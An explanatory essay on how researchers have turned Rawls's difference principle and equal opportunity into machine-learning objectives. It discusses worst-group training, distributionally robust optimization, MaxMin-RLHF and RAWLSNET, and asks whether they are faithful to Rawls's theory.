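# Operationalizing a theory of justice in machine learning: what makes it faithful and what makes it succeed

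## The question, Rawls's theory and the machine-learning terms needed

To operationalize a theory of justice is to turn its concepts and principles into something a system can compute, measure or optimize. Since the early 2010s, researchers in machine learning, where programs learn from past examples to make predictions, have done this with principles that philosophers wrote for laws and economies. For example, a bank might require its lending model to make mistakes equally often for men and women. Whoever wrote that requirement has operationalized a view about equality, even if they had no philosopher in mind.

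It is much less clear what would count as doing this well. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (2020), Alan Lundgard, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked "what does it mean for a theory to be operationalized successfully?" He was discussing a case in which Hashimoto and colleagues took a rule that the American philosopher John Rawls devised for social and economic inequalities and used it to divide the accuracy of a text auto-complete model between speakers of a majority and a minority dialect. Lundgard thought the product might still insult the people it was supposed to help.

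His answer has two parts. The system has to be true to the theory as its author stated it, and its builders have to apply the theory where the author intended, under the social conditions the author had in mind. A team that built every clause of Rawls's theory into a texting app could meet the first requirement and fail the second, which is roughly why Lundgard called the theory misapplied but did not call it flawed.

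Lundgard also borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's distinction between the measure and the rule of a distributive principle. The measure is what the principle distributes, such as income or opportunities. The rule is how the principle distributes it, such as equally or to the greatest benefit of the worst off. In "equal income and wealth", income and wealth are the measure and equality is the rule. Machine-learning researchers tend to treat the two as a single "fairness metric". Lundgard's example is equal predictive accuracy, which requires a model to be right as often for one group of people as for another. Its measure is accuracy and its rule is equality.

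Separating what is distributed from how it is distributed helps to diagnose a result that looks unfair. The developers may have distributed the right thing badly, or they may have chosen the wrong thing to distribute, however well they distributed it. Lundgard found that researchers sometimes distribute recognizable goods such as loans or university places, but that in the great majority of cases the measure is a statistic about the model itself.

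Rawls is the natural test case because so many of these researchers have used his theory. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia called him "AI's favorite philosopher" in a 2019 column, *AI Researchers Are Pushing Bias Out of Algorithms*. Procaccia based this on one paper that drew prominently on Rawls and was among five, out of 2,473 submissions, to win an award at a leading conference in 2018. But Lundgard lists several other attempts to formalize parts of Rawls's theory. Rawls was also unusually explicit about what his principles were for, so a reader can check an algorithm against the text.

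The question also applies to theories other than Rawls's. Researchers have written mathematical versions of equal opportunity, and the United Nations' Human Development Index turns a rival account of well-being into figures for health, education and income. In both cases, one can ask whether the numbers are faithful to the idea and whether the idea was meant for that use.

### Rawls's theory

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, set out a view that he called justice as fairness, and he went on revising it for thirty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the final wording of its two principles, from 2001. In slightly plainer words they are:

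1. Each person has the same claim to a fully adequate set of basic liberties, compatible with the same set for everyone else.
2. Social and economic inequalities must satisfy two conditions. They must attach to offices and positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society.

The second of those conditions is the difference principle, the part of Rawls that machine-learning researchers have mostly used.

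Rawls ranks his principles. A society must secure the basic liberties, which include the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and freedom from arbitrary arrest, before it turns to the second principle. Within the second principle, fair equality of opportunity comes before the difference principle. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. For example, the ranking forbids a government to exempt college students from a military draft on the grounds that educated civilians make the economy grow faster. A draft drastically restricts liberty, and no economic gain, however large, can justify imposing it unequally.

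Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them have the same prospects, whether they were born rich or poor. If talent and ambition are spread evenly across social classes, about a quarter of the people in any broad type of occupation should come from the poorest quarter of families. Rawls thought this would take public money for the schooling of the less well-off, in addition to laws against biased hiring.

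For the difference principle the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers four imaginary economies, with the average lifetime income each would bring to a typical member of three groups:

| Group | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C | Economy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least advantaged | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Most advantaged | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |

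The difference principle picks C, where the least advantaged do best. A rule of strict equality would pick A, even though everybody is poorer in A than in C. If the groups are the same size, a rule of maximizing total income would pick D. All three rules are applied to income, so the disagreement is entirely about the rule and not the measure.

That table compares life prospects. Rawls's example is the gap between someone who starts out in the entrepreneurial class and someone who starts out among unskilled laborers. He argued that this gap is justifiable only if narrowing it would make the laborers even worse off, for instance because entrepreneurs' higher rewards encourage investment and innovation that eventually raise wages. He declined to say how far this is true, but held that anyone defending the inequality has to argue something of the kind.

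Income is only a part of Rawls's measure. The whole of it he called primary goods, the things any citizen needs whatever their aims in life:

- basic rights and liberties
- freedom to move about and to choose an occupation
- the powers that come with offices and other responsible positions
- wealth and income
- what Rawls called the social bases of self-respect, meaning the recognition by institutions that gives people a sense of their own worth.

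According to *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)*, the liberty principle covers the first two items on the list, fair equality of opportunity covers offices and positions, and the difference principle covers income and wealth, while self-respect depends on all of the principles working together. The list excludes health and intelligence, which Rawls regarded as natural goods that institutions influence but do not directly control. Capability theorists such as the economist Amartya Sen reject the list as a measure and would look instead at capabilities, a person's real opportunities to be and do what they have reason to value.

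Rawls defended the two principles with a thought experiment, the original position, in which representatives of all citizens meet to choose the principles for their society. None of them knows the class, race, sex, talents or religion of the person they represent, how rich the society is, or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics and psychology, and they know that everyone wants more primary goods rather than fewer. Rawls called this lack of particular knowledge the veil of ignorance. It keeps the choice fair because nobody can tailor a principle to his own case. Without it, a person who knew he was wealthy might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust.

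Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls has the parties reason this way when they compare his principles with maximizing average utility. People often also call the difference principle "the maximin rule", because it raises the lowest position as high as possible. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warned that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things".

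Early in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) limits the theory's reach in two ways. First, its principles are for the basic structure of society, meaning the major institutions taken together: the constitution, the legal protection of freedom of thought, markets, property in the means of production, and the family. He chose this subject because the effects of these institutions "are so profound and present from the start". People are born into different positions within them, and those positions shape what they can expect from life before they have done anything to deserve it. He added that the same principles might not work for private associations or smaller groups. It is not obvious whether an algorithm belongs to the basic structure. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI increasingly shapes how the basic structure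 operates, and that egalitarian principles apply to AI in that role.

The second limit is that Rawls mostly did ideal theory. He assumed that people are generally willing to comply with just principles, and that conditions are reasonably favorable, so that hunger or a collapsing state does not prevent cooperation. Punishment, civil disobedience and compensation for past injustice belong to nonideal theory, and he called these "the pressing and urgent matters". He started with the ideal case because he believed it gave the only systematic way to understand the urgent ones, but many later philosophers dispute this.

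### Training, loss and fairness metrics

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a lender that wants to predict who will repay a loan can use a model instead of writing rules by hand. The lender collects records of past borrowers, each with some facts about the person (income, debts, years in a job) and whether they repaid. The model uses these facts to calculate a probability of repayment. Training means adjusting the parameters until those probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

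"As closely as possible" needs a number, and that number is the loss. One simple choice is the squared gap between prediction and outcome, with repayment counted as 1 and default as 0. If the model gives a borrower a 0.9 chance of repaying and she repays, the loss on her record is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If she defaults it is 0.81. Training then looks for the parameters that make the average over all the records small:

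L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, n for the number of records, xᵢ and yᵢ for the facts and the outcome in record i, and ℓ for the loss on that record. Developers usually check the finished model on records they held back from training. They often turn its probabilities into yes-or-no predictions and report its accuracy, the share of people for whom the prediction is correct.

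A low average loss can hide a high loss for a small group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 borrowers belong to a majority group and 100 to a minority, and, for simplicity, that the loss is the share of wrong predictions. One model is wrong about 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority, so its overall loss is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. A second model is wrong about 8% of the majority and 10% of the minority, for an overall loss of 8.2%. Ordinary training would select the first model, because each group counts in proportion to its size and the minority's 30% error rate adds only 3 percentage points to the overall loss. A developer who looked at worst-group loss, the average error on whichever group the model serves worst, would choose the second, because its worst-group loss is 10% rather than 30%.

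A prediction can also be wrong in two ways, which can matter very differently to the person it is about. The standard example is COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to help decide bail, sentencing and parole by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A false positive is someone the tool marks as high risk who does not reoffend, and a false negative is someone it marks as low risk who does. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend that the tool marks as high risk. The false negative rate is the share of people who do reoffend that it marks as low risk.

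The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the field to a dispute over this tool. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The defense was that a given score meant the same thing for both groups: Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements were true. An invented example, with 100 people in each group, shows how they can be:

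| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| Scored high risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend (60%) | 25, of whom 15 reoffend (60%) |
| Scored low risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend (20%) | 75, of whom 15 reoffend (20%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A high score carries the same 60% chance of reoffending in both groups, and a low score the same 20%, which satisfies a metric called predictive parity. Yet a member of group X who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high score as a member of group Y who won't. This violates equalized odds, which requires both error rates to match across groups. Soon after the ProPublica article, computer scientists proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can satisfy both metrics unless it predicts perfectly.

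Both sides in this dispute shared a rule, equality, but disagreed about the measure it should apply to. One side wanted the reliability of a score to be equal, and the other wanted the risk of suffering a mistake to be equal. The theorem is about what happens when someone requires both. There are many more metrics, and the philosopher Brian Hedden has surveyed eleven. Most of them change the measure but keep equality as the rule.

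A developer can meet a demand for equal accuracy by making the model worse for the group it serves better, which helps no one. Equality had the same drawback in the table of economies. Rawls's rule, applied to accuracy, would instead require the developer to choose the model with the highest accuracy for its worst-served group.

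## How a principle of justice becomes a training objective

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes the auto-complete model that Lundgard criticized. The paper addresses a problem common to speech recognizers, translation systems and similar products. A speech recognizer, for example, can be very accurate overall and still fail people with a minority accent. The paper presents its remedy as a "direct instantiation" of what Rawls wrote about distributive justice and stability.

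Suppose the users fall into K groups. Write αₖ for group k's share of the users and Rₖ(θ) for the average loss that a model with parameters θ causes that group. Ordinary training then looks for the θ that minimizes

R(θ) = α₁R₁(θ) + α₂R₂(θ) + … + α_K R_K(θ)

The worst-group objective is to minimize

R_max(θ) = max{R₁(θ), R₂(θ), …, R_K(θ)}

The shares have dropped out of the second formula. Only the group with the highest loss counts, and its size makes no difference.

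For example, suppose a developer has to choose between two models for a service whose majority group makes up 90% of users:

| | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Model B | 88% | 75% | 86.7% |

If the loss is the share of wrong predictions, A's average loss is 8.5% and B's is 13.3%, so the ordinary objective selects A. The worst-group loss is 40% for A and 25% for B, so the worst-group objective selects B. If 1,000 users make one request each, B makes 15 fewer mistakes than A for the minority but 63 more for the majority.

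### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

A developer who knows everyone's group can calculate the worst-group loss directly. Hashimoto and colleagues assumed that the developer lacks this information, because online services often hold no demographic data and it may be unclear in advance which groups need protection. They reweighted the data instead.

Imagine giving each record a weight, where the weights average 1. A weight of 2 counts a record twice and a weight of 0 deletes it. Ordinary training gives every record a weight of 1. The distance of any other set of weights from this can be measured by the average of (w − 1)², which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence. The developer picks a maximum distance r and trains the model to do well under the worst reweighting within it:

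R_dro(θ; r) = the largest value of (1/n) × Σ wᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), over all weights within distance r

This technique is called distributionally robust optimization, or DRO.

One possible reweighting counts only the minority. With 1,000 records, it gives each of the 100 minority records a weight of 10 and every other record a weight of 0. Its distance is 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9. If r is at least 9, this reweighting is allowed, so R_dro, the loss under the worst allowed reweighting, is at least the minority's average loss. By reducing R_dro, the developer therefore lowers an upper bound on the minority's average loss without knowing which records belong to the minority. The same bound applies to every other group of at least 100 records.

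Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a distance of (1/α − 1)² is always enough to protect a group with share α. For a group with a tenth of the users, this distance is 81, far more than the example needs. The developer only has to guess how small the smallest group might be.

A known mathematical result reduces the search through every reweighting to a much simpler problem. The developer chooses a threshold η and minimizes the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)², where ℓ is the loss on a record. Records with a loss below the threshold have no effect, and squaring makes large losses count for much more than moderate ones. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.4 contributes nothing, a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04 and a loss of 1.5 contributes 1. This takes only a small change to ordinary training code, and the developer can try several thresholds.

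The ceiling can be far too high, though. If each prediction is simply right or wrong, the worst reweighting puts all the weight on the mistakes. For models A and B, the distances of those reweightings are about 10.8 and 6.5, well within 81, so the ceiling is a 100% loss for both models and gives no reason to prefer either. A graded loss helps, and the ceiling is closest to the truth when everyone in a group suffers about the same loss. The paper also notes that if a generally well-served group contains some people with very high losses, the method may concentrate on them and neglect the group that is worse off on average. Records that a malicious user has corrupted are also a problem, because they can look just like a poorly served minority.

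### How average-loss training drives a minority away

People who get bad predictions may stop using a product. The company then has less data from their group, and its next model may serve the group even worse. In the authors' model of this process, the number of users from group k in the next round is

λₖ(next) = λₖ(now) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and bₖ is the number of newcomers.

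Suppose that in each round, each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate, and nobody joins. Model A, starting with 900 majority and 100 minority users, has 855 and 60 after one round and about 812 and 36 after two. Even without retraining, the minority's share falls from 10% to about 4%, whereas under model B it would still be about 7.5%. A company that retrained A on the remaining users would give the minority less than half its original weight in the average, and could give up more of the minority's accuracy for a small gain in the majority's.

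Minimizing average loss can come to favor one group even when the groups start out equal. In an example from the paper, a service has to give everyone the same number. Half the users want −1 and half want 1, the loss is the squared distance from what they want, and the share who stay is e^(−loss). The average loss is lowest at 0, where everyone has a loss of 1 and each group keeps 37% of its users. Now suppose that chance shifts the population so that 60% want 1 and 40% want −1. The number with the lowest average loss moves to 0.2, the losses become 0.64 and 1.44, and the larger group keeps 53% of its users while the smaller keeps only 24%. The balance at 0 is provably unstable, so any disturbance grows until the service gives one group exactly what it wants. The worst-group objective would keep the number at 0 whatever the groups' shares were.

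They found the same thing in a simulation with two groups of 1,000 and a classifier that at first served both about equally well. When the classifier was trained to minimize average loss, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds on most runs. With DRO it stayed at about 80%, and at 75% in a test where the smaller group made up only 1% of the data. They also proved that no group will shrink below the assumed minimum share if the worst loss stays under a certain limit. But the limit depends on how readily users leave, and they conceded that it is hard to check in practice.

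Hashimoto and colleagues read Rawls as holding that the difference principle is stable because minorities consent to it and try to maintain it. The researchers treat a user's continued use of a product as the counterpart to this consent.

### The auto-complete experiment

A test with people used 366,361 tweets from a collection that earlier researchers had divided into African-American English and Standard American English by estimating the writers' demographics. The tweets were combined into five mixtures, with 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% African-American English. Two auto-complete systems were trained on each mixture, one to minimize average loss and one with DRO, making ten in all. They used bigram models, which predict the next word from the previous one and were very simple even for 2018.

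The evaluators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker copied ten tweets in one of the two dialects by clicking on an on-screen keyboard, with suggestions from one of the ten systems, and then took a survey. The target was 50 people for each combination of dialect and system, or 1,000 responses in all.

The median satisfaction of workers who copied African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 out of 5 with average-loss training to 4.0 with DRO. The share who would keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for workers who copied Standard American English tweets. These results are partly simulated because running a live service would have cost too much. The study used the survey answers to estimate how each group would respond to each mixture of users, then calculated how the two populations would change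 over time.

It is unclear how far this result applies to speakers of African-American English. Lundgard points out that the researchers collected no demographic information from the workers, who did the task as if they spoke the dialect assigned to them. He concludes that the experiment cannot show whether real speakers want more accurate predictions. The survey questions were also rather indirect. The survey measured satisfaction, according to the paper's appendix, by asking workers how happy they were with the paid task as a whole, and it measured retention by asking whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing.

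Unexpectedly, under DRO, the workers copying African-American English were more satisfied than those copying Standard American English. The workers' comments suggested that they valued a correctly completed slang word more than a correctly completed common one. The training loss treated both kinds of word the same, so accuracy and satisfaction diverged slightly even in this small test.

### The substitutions

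To get from Rawls to this system, the authors had to replace nearly every noun in the difference principle:

| In Rawls's theory | In the auto-complete system |
|---|---|
| Citizens | Users |
| Primary goods | Accuracy of predictions |
| Society's major institutions | One model |
| Life prospects | Error on a typing task |
| The least advantaged | The group with the highest average loss |
| Citizens' support for their institutions | Users' decision to stay |

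The paper states the second row explicitly, describing predictive accuracy as "a resource to be allocated". The other rows follow from how it sets up the problem. It is debatable whether accuracy is the right thing to distribute and whether the difference principle requires only raising the minimum.

Hashimoto and colleagues wrote that their arguments inherit the standard criticisms of Rawls, such as the objection that he is too averse to risk, and left the search for a suitable philosophical framework to others. They also called the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the "minority" it protects may differ from the groups known to have suffered discrimination.

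### Later systems described as Rawlsian

Many later researchers have adopted some form of worst-group training, usually with known groups. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, sets three objectives side by side: the total loss, the loss of the worst-off individual and the average loss of the worst-off group. He calls the last of these "an inter-group Rawlsian paradigm coupled with intra-group utilitarianism", because a group's loss is itself an average and can hide a member who does terribly. He prefers to look at individuals, and proposes an objective that runs from one extreme to the other:

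L(θ; λ) = (1/λ) × log((1/n) × Σ e^(λℓᵢ))

When λ is close to 0, the formula gives a value close to the average loss, and when λ is very large, it gives a value close to the worst individual's loss. If nine users have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1, the average is 0.19, while the formula gives 0.24 for λ = 1 and 0.77 for λ = 10.

*Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines a "Rawls classifier" that minimizes the error rate of the worst-off subgroup. The paper divides people by their true outcome as well as by race or gender, so women who would repay a loan and women who would default are separate subgroups. This stops a developer from hiding many false negatives behind good overall accuracy for women. The paper also gives a way to adapt an existing model without retraining it.

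*MinMax fairness* (Barsotti and Koçer, 2022) criticizes earlier technical papers for not explaining how their methods follow from Rawls, and tries to supply the argument from the veil of ignorance. Barsotti and Koçer both work at the Dutch bank ING, and their example is a model for credit decisions, a use that Hashimoto and colleagues had warned against for their own method. They define a fair model as one that makes no more systematic errors for any one subgroup than for the others, which sounds more like equality than maximin.

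The same thing happens in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey that lists "Rawlsian fairness" as a standard category. It describes the aim as maximizing the outcomes of the worst-performing group, but says that developers achieve this by minimizing the variance between groups. Minimizing variance can conflict with that aim. A model that was 70% accurate for every group would have no variance between groups, but the minority would do better under model B, which is 75% accurate for them.

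### Maximin training of language models

Since 2024, researchers have applied the same idea to chatbots. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original chatbot.

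A single reward model has to average over people who disagree. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the resulting chatbot must fall short of what a group wants by an amount that grows as the group gets smaller and its tastes more unusual. In their experiments with two groups of equal size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second's 70%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy rose to 72% for the first group and fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than chance.

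Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group and choose the chatbot π that maximizes

min{r₁(π), …, r_K(π)} − β × D(π, π₀)

Here rₖ(π) is the average reward that group k's reward model gives to the responses of the chatbot π, D measures how far π has drifted from the original chatbot π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. At each step the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favor. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, the algorithm first sorts people by which reward model best predicts their choices, refits the reward models, and repeats both steps. The authors credit the objective to the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and do not cite Rawls.

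In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated the human annotators and also judged the results. For one pair of groups, it preferred the maximin chatbot's responses to the original model's 57.5% and 60% of the time. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on equal numbers from each group scored 56% and 52%. This is the right comparison because the maximin chatbot also seems to have been trained on groups of equal size. In two other pairs, the worse-off group gained only about 1 and 3 percentage points, on a test of 50 prompts. The method can therefore work with simulated people, but the gains are small and uncertain.

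Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, call MaxMin-RLHF the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences, but found that it does badly when the worst-off group is also small. They repeated one of its experiments, in which a majority likes positive film reviews and a minority likes short ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before the method came close to treating the groups equally. The objective ignores a group's size, but developers still have to learn what the group wants, and a small group provides few examples. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore learn the groups' shared tastes from everyone's data, and use each group's own data only for what is distinctive about it. They report win rates up to 20% higher than with MaxMin-RLHF.

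Other researchers have softened the objective. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains directly on the comparisons, and includes a version that minimizes

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst-group loss

Given the losses of models A and B, the choice switches from A to B once χ exceeds about 0.24. A developer who thinks pure maximin harms the majority too much can therefore still give the minority extra weight. *TPO* (2026) also builds on worst-group training, to handle cases where preferences in deployment differ from those in the training data.

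None of this seems to be settled practice. *MPO* (2025) describes maximin training as unstable and resource-intensive because it requires several reward models and competing objectives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of the work is still at the preprint stage.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids part of the conflict by letting a chatbot give different groups different responses. Unlike a constitution, which all citizens must share, a chatbot's answers can differ between users with accounts. Suppose half the users want only one response and the other half want only another. If everyone must get the same treatment, maximin can do no better than choose between the responses at random, which satisfies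 each user half the time. A service that can tell the groups apart can satisfy everyone.

Their method aims to serve each group about as well as the best single policy for that group would, which is more demanding than raising the minimum. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons for training. For the worst-served group, the best fixed choice of coffees would have been 1.08 times as satisfying as what their method provided, compared with 1.28 times for a standard method that treats everyone alike.

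## Faithfulness to the rule: priority, completeness and who is worst off

Hashimoto and colleagues, like most of the researchers who followed them, took the difference principle from Rawls and left the rest of his theory behind. Lundgard objects that this ignores lexical priority, which puts equal liberty and fair equality of opportunity first. (He also objects that accuracy has replaced primary goods, which is a problem with the measure and not the rule.)

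### The principles that come first

Rawls's text supports Lundgard. Rawls used the name "natural aristocracy" for a society that combines the difference principle with a weaker kind of equal opportunity. Its laws open every career to everyone, but nobody corrects for family background, and the talented may grow richer as long as the poor benefit. Rawls rejected this because being born into a rich family is as arbitrary a reason for success as being born with a talent. He added in a footnote that an ideal feudal system might also try to fulfill the difference principle. A developer who uses the principle alone is therefore close to a view that Rawls rejected.

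The full wording of the difference principle, reproduced in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice*, also makes it subject to "just savings", meaning what each generation owes to later ones. Machine-learning papers don't usually mention this condition.

In a training objective, lexical priority would be a constraint. The developer would discard every model that violates the earlier principles, and only then look for the lowest worst-group loss among those that remain. Many developers would find it more natural to add a penalty:

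worst-group loss + c × (violation of equal opportunity)

For any finite c, a large enough gain for the worst-off group can outweigh a violation. Suppose a hiring model's worst-group error falls from 25% to 15% if it favors applicants from rich families. The penalty version accepts this model whenever the penalty for the violation is less than 10 percentage points, whereas lexical priority rejects it however much the error falls.

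Some researchers have started with the earlier principle. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), Heidari and colleagues formalized Rawlsian equality of opportunity mathematically for machine learning. Anyone writing such a formula must decide which differences between people may justify unequal results. Rawls allows differences in talent and the willingness to use it.

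Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021), in *RAWLSNET*, apply that answer to a model of society. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. In their main example, talent and family background influence test scores, scores and background influence admission to a prestigious college, and college and background influence who gets a good job. The condition they want is

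P(good job | talent, background) = P(good job | talent)

Equally talented people should have the same chance of a good job, whatever their background. The program changes the college's admission rates until they do.

For example, suppose talented people from richer families have an 80% chance of a good job if they attend the college and 40% if they don't, while those from poorer families have a 70% chance if they attend and 20% if they don't. If the college admits 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, their overall chances of a good job are 64% and 35%. Admitting 88% of the second group would bring both to 64%. The real calculation is harder because the college sees test scores, not talent, and the chances must also match for less talented applicants. When a shortage of jobs or some other limit makes an exact match impossible, RAWLSNET searches for the closest one.

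Liu and colleagues change admissions and leave hiring alone because they also want employers to choose the best-qualified applicant, which philosophers call formal equality of opportunity. An engineering firm can fully meet that standard in a country where only men may attend engineering school. The result violates fair equality of opportunity, but the firm still shouldn't hire engineers who never studied engineering, so the remedy has to come before the hiring decision. Changing admissions captures Rawls's principle much better than requiring equal hiring rates would.

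It still omits a good deal. It requires knowing how talent is distributed, either from experts or by inferring it from other data. The main example leaves out ambition. Poorer children still get worse schooling, which the college then makes up for, whereas Rawls wanted public money spent on the schooling itself.

Rawls gives some reason to doubt that anyone can faithfully operationalize only part of the theory. He wrote of ideas such as the basic structure, lexical order and the least favored position that "by themselves none of these could be expected to work". In the theory, fair equality of opportunity helps to make the whole system of cooperation fair, so that whatever distribution results is just and nobody has to inspect each person's share. Rawls thought that the question of how best to divide a fixed stock of goods among particular people had no answer apart from such a system. Hashimoto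 and colleagues come close to asking that question when they describe accuracy as a resource to be allocated.

But if faithfulness required the whole theory, every machine-learning system would fail, and the test couldn't distinguish between them. A texting app, for example, can't guarantee freedom of conscience. It seems more useful to ask whether a system affects what the higher-ranked principles protect. Auto-complete barely does, but a tool that informs bail decisions affects liberty and a hiring model affects opportunity, so skipping those principles is much more serious in these cases. It also matters which principle a developer implements. RAWLSNET leaves out only one higher-ranked principle, while a developer who starts with the difference principle leaves out two.

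### Whether maximin is the difference principle

Lundgard and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) both describe maximin and the difference principle as the same rule. Rawls wrote that he had "carefully avoided" the name "maximin", which he thought invited confusion with a rule for choosing under uncertainty and hid how specialized his principle was. The difference principle applies mainly to the basic structure of society, and it compares the expectations of representative people.

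Maximin also lacks a rule for breaking ties, which leximin provides. *Fairly Wired* (2025), a paper on sharing out electricity, defines leximin as maximizing the smallest benefit, then the second smallest among the options that remain, and so on up. Rawls described a version of this for social positions, the lexical difference principle, but he didn't expect anyone to need it, because he thought that if the better off stood to gain a lot, there would surely be some way to make the worse off gain too.

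That is plausible for an economy, where a government can tax the gains and spend the money on the poor, but less plausible for a model. A speech recognizer, for example, might never be able to exceed 60% accuracy for people with very bad phone lines. Under maximin, 70% and 95% accuracy for everyone else would then be equally good, while under leximin 95% would be better.

Both rules differ more from what Rawls intended than from each other. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that most writers read the difference principle as leximin, although Rawls called it a "limited aggregative principle" in the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*. Under such a principle, a least advantaged group has priority, and within that group one member's gain can outweigh another's loss.

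The four plans below show how far apart the readings can be. Plans 2 and 3 are Tungodden and Vallentyne's numbers multiplied by ten.

| | Worst off | Middle | Best off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Plan 3 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Plan 4 | 20 | 20 | 110 |

| Reading of the principle | Choice |
|---|---|
| Smallest variance | Plan 1 |
| Maximin | Plan 3 or Plan 4 |
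| Leximin | Plan 4 |
| Greatest benefit to a least advantaged group | Plan 2 |

In the last reading, the least advantaged are all those whose benefit is below a cutoff, set at 50 more than the worst-off person's benefit. We add up everyone's benefits, counting each only up to the cutoff. Plan 2 has a cutoff of 60 and a total of 10 + 50 + 60 = 120. Plans 3 and 4 have a cutoff of 70 and a total of 20 + 20 + 70 = 110. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* uses the smallest-variance reading.

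Averaging within groups, which Rigobon regarded as utilitarian, therefore makes worst-group loss closer to what Rawls intended than a rule that looks for the single worst-off individual.

Tungodden and Vallentyne also proved that the group reading is hard to separate from maximin. They assume that gains to the least advantaged group take absolute priority over gains to others, and that judgments are never circular (X more just than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X). If the group is everyone below some percentage of the average or median, up to 100%, then the principle can never prefer the option in which the worst-off person has less, as long as the worst-off person belongs to the group in both options. This result covers one of the cutoffs Rawls suggested, half the median income.

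The trouble arises, for example, when one option gives three people benefits of 1, 2 and 12, another gives them 1, 3 and 5, and the least advantaged are defined as those below the average. The averages are 5 and 3, so the capped totals are 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 and 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and the first option wins. Yet the second person, who is among the least advantaged in the first option, would be better off in the second. The third person's 12 raises the cutoff, which makes the first option look better for the least advantaged. A cutoff tied to the lowest benefit, as in the four plans, avoids this problem. So a developer who uses maximin departs from what Rawls said he meant, but perhaps not far from what his principle implies under the usual definitions of the least advantaged.

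In his later work, Rawls also tied the difference principle to a starting point of equal division. He imagines a society moving away from equal incomes step by step, as long as each step benefits both the more and the less advantaged. The society stops when the next step would make the less advantaged worse off, and that is the point the difference principle selects. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) replies that nothing justifies taking the steps in this order. One could instead compare equal division directly with the arrangement that has the highest average income, and everybody might gain from that move as well.

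The same thing can happen with accuracy. Suppose the best equal model is right 70% of the time for both groups. Model A from the earlier example, at 95% for the majority and 60% for the minority, leaves the minority worse off than equality would. Model B, at 88% and 75%, improves on equality for both groups, but so would a third model at 93% and 72%, which has a higher average than B. The benchmark rules out A but doesn't determine which of the other two is better. Otsuka defends the difference principle on different grounds, roughly that it is unreasonable to ask people to give something up so that others, who would be better off than them anyway, can have even more.

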